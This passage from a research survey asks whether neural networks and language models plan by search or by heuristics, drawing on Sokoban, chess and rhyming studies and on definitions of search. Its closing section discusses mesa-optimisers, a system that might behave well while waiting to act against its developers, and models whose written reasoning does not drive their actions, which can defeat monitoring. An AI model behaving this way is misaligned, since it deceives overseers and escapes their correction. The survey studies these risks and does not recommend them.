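The three studies show that Leela represents future moves, sometimes along more than one line, and that these representations affect which move it chooses. None of them found a value attached to each line or a step that selects the line with the highest value. Their evidence covers the squares of future moves, not complete future boards.

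### Reading and rewriting plans in Sokoban

Researchers have followed plans in more detail in networks that play Sokoban. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained such networks using only rewards, without giving them a planner or a model of the game. Their best-known design, DRC(3,3), has three layers, which run three times before each action, and a memory that lasts from one action to the next. It solved 99% of the standard test levels.

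Guez and colleagues used only their agent's behaviour to judge whether it planned. They held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. One would expect these results from a planner, but good heuristics that refine an answer over several rounds might produce them too.

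Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on an agent of this design. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but it did far better than a probe given the square itself. The predictions for the whole board, taken together, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

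The researchers then edited these routes. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path to a target. The agent normally took the short path. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short path and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. They left the rest of the long path unedited and counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long path. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the levels for the agent's path and 80.6% for the box's. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

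This answers the correlation objection better than damaging a square does. If the represented route were only a by-product of a decision the network made some other way, rewriting part of the route should not cause the agent to complete a different one. The result shows that the network uses the plan, but not how it forms the plan.

Bush and colleagues found signs that the network builds its plan gradually. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. They also compared versions of the network saved during training and found that extra time reliably helped only once the network's representations of future moves were well developed.

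Bush and colleagues tested blocked routes using levels where walls appear or disappear during play, and found examples of the agent adapting its plan. In other examples, the network represented a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was impossible. This suggests that the network evaluates plans, but these are individual cases, and Bush and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

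### Readable but unused

A probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to what a network uses. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) network and tested several probes on difficult levels. They measured how well each probe predicted the future, and how often an edit based on it changed the agent's action as intended:

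| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (out of 100) | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Directions of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| The next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| The next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Three of the four probes detected information that, at least in that form, had little effect on the agent's actions. For the boxes, the success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and ignored pushes that would obviously leave a box stuck. The success rate for the agent's directions is much lower than in Bush and colleagues' experiment, which used simple levels designed to have two clear routes.

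The network also gets extra time to compute by sometimes walking in circles before a push that it can't undo. Its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. Forcing it to wait for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, partly because it no longer pushed the first box too early.

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search much as this section does. They found no value attached to each plan and no sign of several plans at once, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search.

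### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the same network and found competing routes that the earlier study had missed. The network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square of the board. In many channels, a high number means that the agent will push a box (or walk) in that channel's direction when it reaches the square. When the researchers erased what 59 route-storing channels had retained from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

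The network builds a route for a box in four stages:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as possible parts of a route.
2. It extends the routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Continuing straight ahead gets more weight than turning.
3. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative number. The connections that extended the route carry this number back along it and erase the last few squares, so that a turn the network had passed over can develop instead.
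4. Where routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the others until the strongest remains.

The researchers tested the third stage by changing the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones. In their main example, the network then planned a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking. In a larger test drawn from 512 levels, the same change prevented backtracking in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 49% in the channels for the next few moves. To test the fourth stage, they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

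The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes tended to fade before they were complete. The researchers multiplied the strength of the route-extending connections by 1.4 and replaced the network's final stage, which works only on boards of the original size. The modified network solved a 40-by-40 level.

The network usually finds the shortest route without comparing lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues put two unfinished routes for the same box into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore takes whichever route connects first and most strongly, which is normally the shortest because routes grow one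 square at a time.

These experiments show more components of search than any of the Leela studies. The network represents future positions of boxes, develops alternative partial routes, rejects those that hit obstacles and selects one. Evaluation is the weakest component, because the network doesn't predict a total reward for each plan. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the strengths of the routes as a kind of learned value and call the network a mesa-optimizer, but whether such local rules amount to search depends on how search is defined. They found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

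### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce text one token at a time, so a model could write a line of verse without planning its ending and select a rhyme only at the last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works this way. They approximated the model's activity with "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influence one another.

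In the main example, the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which set up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the wording to lead up to "habit" instead.

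Researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the original couplet, changing the planned word worked only at the line break. A feature that simply made "green" more likely wherever it was active should have worked at later positions too.

Claude 3.5 Haiku thus had two candidate words and used one to shape the line. Lindsey and colleagues did not show how it evaluated the two candidates, or that it compared complete lines. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools miss some plans. Artificially activating a feature shows that the model can write towards a given word, but not that it usually chooses one in advance.

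*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict standard, under which a model plans only if the same representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that make it fit. Some models meet it in simple cases. For example, features for "accountant" cause a model to write "an" rather than "a", and removing them changes the output. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

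*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that larger models tend to produce good rhymes in couplets mainly by looking back at the first line. They begin the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line ending direct the model's attention to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyme sound from there.

Rhyming experiments also show that a probe can detect a plan the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and they did so better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activity, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on it.

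*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more widespread success with steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activity. In many models, steering could change the rhyme or the answer to a question. The two results may differ partly because steering can add a stronger signal than a model would produce by itself, while replacement uses activity from another ordinary run.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested whether small open models plan a rhyme at the line break, using 444 pairs and 8,640 generated lines. Changing the activity at the line break determined the next token almost every time, but the effect was gone six words later and the rhyme was unaffected. The intervention therefore worked without creating a plan, and these models chose the rhyme only when they reached it.

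Size may explain the difference, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than the models in this test. If so, planning would begin somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Haiku. Alternatively, the small models might plan in a form that the features do not capture. The Sokoban research gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since the 2024 study found no competing plans in a network where the same group identified them a year later.

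## Whether heuristics and search can be told apart in principle

Whether Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network counts as searching depends partly on the definition of "search", and researchers use at least two.

### Comparing candidates or solving problems

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try any option and gets feedback on how good each one is, and only its final output matters. For example, an algorithm might try many bridge designs and keep the best. A control process acts in the world and gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course as it flies, but it can't fly several courses and keep the one that hit. It may have a simple model of where its target is and still steer by a formula, without comparing alternatives.

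Ivan Vendrov uses "search" for what Demski calls selection. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, he defines it as evaluating multiple candidates before returning the best one, and says a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. In the comments, John Wentworth defines general search by what it achieves, as a process that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. He considers listing actions and checking their consequences only one way to do this, and a very inefficient one. He points out that people working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov agrees, and says this is why he would call human reasoning "not very search-like".

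One can solve simultaneous linear equations without trying wrong answers. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, adding the equations gives 2x = 14, so x is 7 and y is 3. This method, Gauss-Jordan elimination, works for any number of linear equations. Wentworth's definition of search seems to include it, which Vendrov found strange because the method evaluates no possibilities.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition also seems to include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out most tables, but only because tables that cover many problems are too large to build. On an open grid of 100 cells, a table needs 10,000 entries to store the first step of a shortest path for every pair of current cell and target cell. If the objective can be any list of five cells to visit in order, the table needs about 10^12 entries.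 The definition doesn't specify how many objectives make a class broad.

The two definitions give different results for some familiar systems:

| System | Does it evaluate several candidates? | Does it accept a broad class of problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, though it accepts any target temperature |
| Table with a move for every chess position | No | No, unless it has entries for other objectives too |
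| Grandmaster choosing a move in one second | A few at most | Probably not, since the habits involved are specific to winning at chess |
| Chess engine | Yes, often many thousands | Its tree search does, but its evaluation of positions is specific to chess |

The chess grandmaster is the hardest case to classify. With one second to move, a grandmaster cannot examine many lines of play, so the move must come mainly from pattern recognition. Years of slower calculation shaped those patterns, so the move may be the one that a search would have found. With ten minutes, the same player would work through variations as an engine does. Whether a grandmaster searches therefore depends on how much time the player has.

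### Shortest paths from a local rule

A small grid shows how search can emerge from parts that do not search. It has 16 cells, with a block of four walls in the middle. The target cell always has the number 0, and the other open cells start blank. In every round, each of these cells sets its number to one plus the lowest number among its neighbours above, below, left and right. If all its neighbours are blank or walls, it stays blank. The numbers settle as follows:

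| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 5 (start) | wall | wall | 0 (target) |
| Row 3 | 6 | wall | wall | 1 |
| Row 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In the first round, the two cells next to the target change to 1. In the second, the next cells out change to 2, and after six rounds the grid is complete. An agent that always steps to the neighbour with the lowest number goes up from the start and along the top row, reaching the target in five moves, while the route along the bottom takes seven.

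The method works on any grid because each number ends up as the length of the shortest path to the target. The cells next to the target get the right number in the first round. A cell d steps from the target has a neighbour d − 1 steps away and none closer. Suppose that after d − 1 rounds, every cell up to d − 1 steps away has the right number and all farther cells are blank. In the next round, each cell d steps away gets one more than its neighbour's d − 1, which is d. All the cells therefore become correct in turn, and each step to a lower number brings the agent one step closer to the target.

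No rule in this grid lists a route, measures its length or compares it with another. The rule that comes closest picks the lowest neighbour. At the start cell, the 4 above and the 6 below represent the best routes in each direction, so picking the lower number has the same effect as comparing plans. But the grid as a whole performs breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores everything one step from the target, then everything two steps away, and so on.

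The grid also responds to changes as a search would. Suppose someone puts a wall in the top-row cell marked 3 while the agent is still at the start. After three more rounds, the cell above the agent has changed to 8 and the one below is still 6, so the agent goes down instead, avoiding the blocked route before taking a step along it. If someone moves the target, the same rule eventually produces correct numbers for the new position.

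A researcher who studied the grid one cell at a time would find a simple local rule and miss the search that the whole grid carries out. The same could happen with neurons, so a list of local rules doesn't show that a network is only a bag of heuristics. The Sokoban network, like this grid, extends its routes square by square. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's *malign generalization without internal search* gives the example of ants, which may not search individually but do search as a colony. Sometimes the ants end up walking in a circle known as a death spiral, a failure of the colony's search that nobody would guess from the basic pattern of behaviour.

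The answer also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If someone works out the numbers in advance and paints them on the floor, an agent that follows them has a reactive policy. If the agent computes the same numbers itself before each move, most researchers would say it searches.

### Search without a loop

The rule runs six times on 11 cells, for a total of 66 updates. An engineer could build a separate small circuit for each update and arrange the circuits in six layers, each feeding the next. This network would have no loop but would compute the same numbers, so a fixed stack of layers can perform search. Hubinger and colleagues give a real example, TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into how it estimates the value of each action. They think an ordinary network with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm by itself.

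A layered version still differs from a looping one because it cannot continue past its last layer. With six layers, a start cell seven steps from the target stays blank, while a looping version would fill it in after one more round. Saparov and colleagues' graph networks had this kind of limit, failing on paths only slightly longer than those in their training.

Unrolling also lets the engineer remove a search gradually. If the walls and the target never change, the numbers are always the same, so the engineer can delete all 66 circuits and store an arrow in each cell. If only one wall can move, some of the circuits must stay. Many intermediate designs lie between the full search and the stored arrows, each computing a little less at run time, and no particular deletion turns a search into a set of heuristics.

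### Heuristics inside search and search inside heuristics

Practical search programs also contain heuristics, such as the network that proposes and evaluates moves for AlphaGo Zero. Demski observes that choosing which option to evaluate next is itself a control problem, since every evaluation takes computing time. If evaluations took no time, a program could check every option, but if each took forever, it could check none and would have to produce one good answer directly, as a controller does.

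Better heuristics move a program towards the second extreme. They leave fewer options at each step, so there are fewer sequences to compare. If they leave only one option at each step, there is nothing to compare. Vendrov remarks in the comments that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action. Such a search would be indistinguishable from a perfect reactive policy.

Conversely, a reactive policy can start a search as one of its actions. A robot might have the rule "If the way is blocked, run the route planner". It would then use a heuristic to decide when to search, but the route itself would come from the search.

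Reasoning models, language models that write out their working before they answer, seem to choose their methods in a similar way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) distinguishes linear reasoning, which goes straight to an answer, from backtracking, in which the model checks and revises earlier steps. Making the reasoning begin with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright" consistently triggered backtracking, which made responses much longer and improved results on mathematics tests. The models' own choice of method correlated with irrelevant features of the wording rather than with the structure of the problem. They backtracked on factual questions, where it made results worse, and often failed to backtrack on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped. A better heuristic for when to search would have improved their answers even if they searched in the same way.

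### Searching in writing

A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, and this computation may be entirely reactive. But the model can also read what it has already written, so it can write down a candidate, find a fault in it and write down another, just as people use paper to solve problems they can't solve in their heads. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four such habits in written reasoning: abandoning a failed approach, checking intermediate results, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. For example, in the Countdown game, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, a model working backwards might reason that reaching 75 requires a number divisible by some factor of 75.

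Text that resembles a search may not be a good search. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) call an exploration systematic if it takes only valid steps, reaches a solution, and contains no unnecessary steps. The models they tested skipped parts of the problem, returned to the wrong point after a dead end, and repeated failed attempts. In a game where the player must make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model repeated itself 90 times and ran out of space without answering.

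Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why such lapses can go unnoticed. Suppose a problem requires d two-way decisions and has m solutions, and let q be the chance that the model does not skip a branch at a given decision. The chance of finding at least one solution is then

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q at 90% and ten solutions, a model succeeds more than 99.9% of the time when d is 5, 77% when d is 20, and 15% when d is 40. This model would look perfect on a test of easy problems. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although solutions to a real problem often share branches. The models in the study date from early 2025, so their errors are better evidence of how written search can fail than of how often it fails now.

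In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether the search a model writes out determines what it does. They had 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They could read the full reasoning of 14 of the models, and they used another language model to convert 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves considered.

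Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote a larger tree and won more often at high effort than at medium effort. Since its parameters were the same, the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement. The better players considered more first moves, and once the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead did not predict a higher win rate. The models' longest lines averaged 1.8 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Earlier research estimated four to six moves for people, but inferred this from their play rather than from anything they wrote.

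Chen and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting a model's move from its tree. One works back from the end of every line, assuming that each player chooses the best continuation. The other scores only the position immediately after each first move. This short-sighted method predicted better for every language model tested. When the two methods disagreed and one was right, the short-sighted method was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

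They also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and let each model choose again. Deleting the paragraphs that announced the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Also deleting everything about the chosen move changed the model's choice in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. Deleting the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%. Restoring only the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences lowered the 32% to 60% rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis too made little difference.

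These models search by Vendrov's definition, since they write down several moves and their choice depends on what they have written. But they seem to search among single moves, and most of the text that looks like deep planning has little effect. The deletion experiment leaves some doubt, because a paragraph about the first move might also state what the deeper analysis concluded. Restoring that paragraph would then restore the result of the look-ahead without the steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible for a model that often predicts them wrongly.

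A model may be able to do this kind of search without words. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons by repeatedly updating its internal activity instead of writing. They decoded which answer to a multiple-choice question it favoured at each step. It typically spread its probability over several answers, settled on one, and then either kept it or switched. It switched in 32% of cases, and it was 34% more accurate in those cases than in the rest. Replacing the wrong answers with implausible ones shortened the period of exploration by 54%. The model could be searching among the answers, but heuristics that gather evidence at different speeds might also change which answer leads.

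### Measuring how much a system searches

These cases make a sharp line between heuristics and search hard to defend, but the distinction is still useful. A thermostat and a chess engine differ greatly in how they choose actions, and researchers can measure the difference in several ways.

The simplest measure is the number of candidates a system compares for each decision. It is zero for a thermostat, a handful for a language model playing four-in-a-row, and tens of thousands for AlphaZero. Vendrov adds that comparing candidates should account for much of the result. He would not call a network very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters and then acted, because most of the optimisation went into producing the starting point and the error signal. The count also misses the grid, where no rule handles a complete route.

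Choice depth is the number of points where a policy may have to backtrack. It is an exact measure, but it applies only to readable programs in which the choices are marked, like the planning policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote. Nobody can yet count these points reliably in a neural network.

Researchers can measure how much a system gains from extra computation without looking inside it. The gain is large for AlphaGo Zero, small for the Sokoban networks and zero for a lookup table. However, a gain is only a sign that the system computes in stages, and some computations in stages, such as long addition, involve no search.

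The last measure is how well a system pursues a new goal without further training. The numbered grid adapts to any target, while a table of arrows works only for the target it was made for. AlphaGo Zero's network would keep favouring moves that win at Go even if the rule for winning changed. Its tree search could use the new rule only at positions where the game had ended, because it relies on the network's evaluations everywhere else. Doing well on this measure does not prove that a system searches either. The delivery robot's four rules work for a target in any cell because they take the target's position as an input.

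A thermostat scores low on all of these measures, and a chess engine scores high on most. Cases in between score high on some and low on others, which a yes-or-no answer would hide. The grid compares no complete plans but adapts fully to new targets, while the language models in Chen and colleagues' study compare many moves but look only a short way ahead. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. For example, a game-playing program can be analysed as a controller by looking at how well it plays against an opponent, or as a selection process by examining its search tree.

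### A world model without search

An agent that can pursue many new goals must at least know a lot about its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for the outcomes of each action. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

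The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues show how to use such an agent's choices to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

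If P is 50% and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 11 percentage points for goals of depth 50 and about one point for goals of depth 5,000. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal P to within about three points at depth 5,000.

The method is to ask the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts. The agent can press a left or a right button. If it presses left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times in 100 attempts. If it presses right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. An optimal agent presses the right button when k is 29 or less and the left button when k is 30 or more. An observer who knows nothing about the door can learn the 30% by finding the value of k at which the agent switches. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment.

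The proof requires longer goals. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities more accurately from agents that could handle longer goals. This worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

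Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose some of their actions at random. An agent therefore can't avoid encoding a model by acting randomly, although the model an observer can extract is less accurate. The proof for partly random agents requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent need only be good at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, a much smaller set than Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes.

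None of this implies that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. In a small environment, a lookup table could store the best action for every situation, goal and stage of progress towards the goal. It would meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract an accurate world model from it by querying it about the door. But the table never predicts what an action will do. Whoever filled it in put the information about the world into the pattern of its entries.

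*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of an agent that doesn't fully use the information it holds. The researchers took an agent trained to move a simulated arm to chosen positions and extracted a world model from its Q-values, which are its estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, and these were nearly optimal for goals about the arm's speed, which the original agent had never trained on. The original agent held the knowledge needed for the new goals, but turning that knowledge into actions took a separate round of training.

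These results imply that a bag of heuristics that is good at many long tasks must encode as much about its environment as a planner's model does, so relying on heuristics does not remove the need to learn how that environment works. Such a policy might still avoid search at run time, but in a rich environment it might have to be enormous.

### What the distinction matters for in safety

The distinction between heuristics and search matters for AI safety mainly because a system that searches seems to have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the objective that a system represents and uses in its search, and the objective that an observer could infer from its behaviour. An observer can infer an objective for any system. A bottle cap, for example, behaves as if its objective were to behave like a bottle cap, but knowing this doesn't help to predict anything. Hubinger and colleagues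 expect a system that searches with a represented objective to pursue it consistently in new surroundings as well.

They acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for persistent pursuit of a goal. It may not be necessary because a guided missile persistently pursues its target without comparing plans. Demski makes a similar point about plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no obvious target represented inside them. Search may also not be sufficient, because a system could score its plans with one objective today and another tomorrow.

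Barnett argues that a system can generalise harmfully without any internal search. His example is a program that lands a spacecraft on the moon. In training, the landing pad is always red, so the program learns rules based on red ground. When the red area is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. When the red area is to the right, it swaps these settings, and when the red area is directly below, it runs both at 35%. If the real pad is blue and a crater is red, the program will steer competently into the crater. These three rules produce the same outcome as in Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red furniture.

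Hubinger replied that Barnett's general design, in which an agent identifies its situation and runs the matching routine, is still optimisation with an objective that varies by situation. Barnett thought this made the idea of an objective empty. When a person follows the instruction to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, one can invent an objective that this behaviour maximises, but the instruction describes the behaviour better. He added that the choice of description affects which safety tools will work, since a tool designed to detect an objective and a search process for achieving it would fail on his lander.

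Hubinger also doubted that heuristics alone could make a system capable enough to be a serious risk, though he was unsure. Barnett answered that the routines can be arbitrarily complex and that some may perform search. When another commenter asked whether this undermined his argument, Barnett replied that the search would be only a tool, like a route planner, and that the fault would lie in the rules for when to use it. His reply rebuts the claim that harmful behaviour must come from a search with the wrong objective. It does less to show that a system could be dangerous without any search, since the most capable version of his agent relies on search for difficult tasks.

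*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* gives a reason to expect goals in any system with useful superhuman abilities. To succeed despite new obstacles, an algorithm must choose actions for their outcomes, which requires some model of why the actions lead to those outcomes. An algorithm can meet this condition without comparing many candidates. The numbered grid meets it, because moving the target or adding a wall changes the agent's first step. The lander meets it only to a small extent. It corrects its course towards red ground wherever that lies, but none of its three rules would take it around an obstacle.

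Gillen's condition may therefore be more useful for judging danger than the number of plans a system compares. But the kind of search could affect how a system fails. Demski expects that a controller without explicit planning could be severely misaligned, but would not deliberately behave well while waiting for a chance to act against its developers. Vendrov suspects that, at equal levels of ability, systems that search are more brittle and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. He adds that at the limit of ability both kinds could be lethal. Neither offers experimental evidence.

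The distinction also affects how far developers can rely on reading a model's reasoning. If the written search determined the action, a harmful plan would have to appear in the text before the model could carry it out. Chen and colleagues warn that a model can write out a structured search and still choose by other means, so monitoring the text alone may miss what drives its behaviour. Their deletion experiment suggests that developers could check for this by removing the part of the reasoning that supposedly led to an action and seeing whether the model still takes it.
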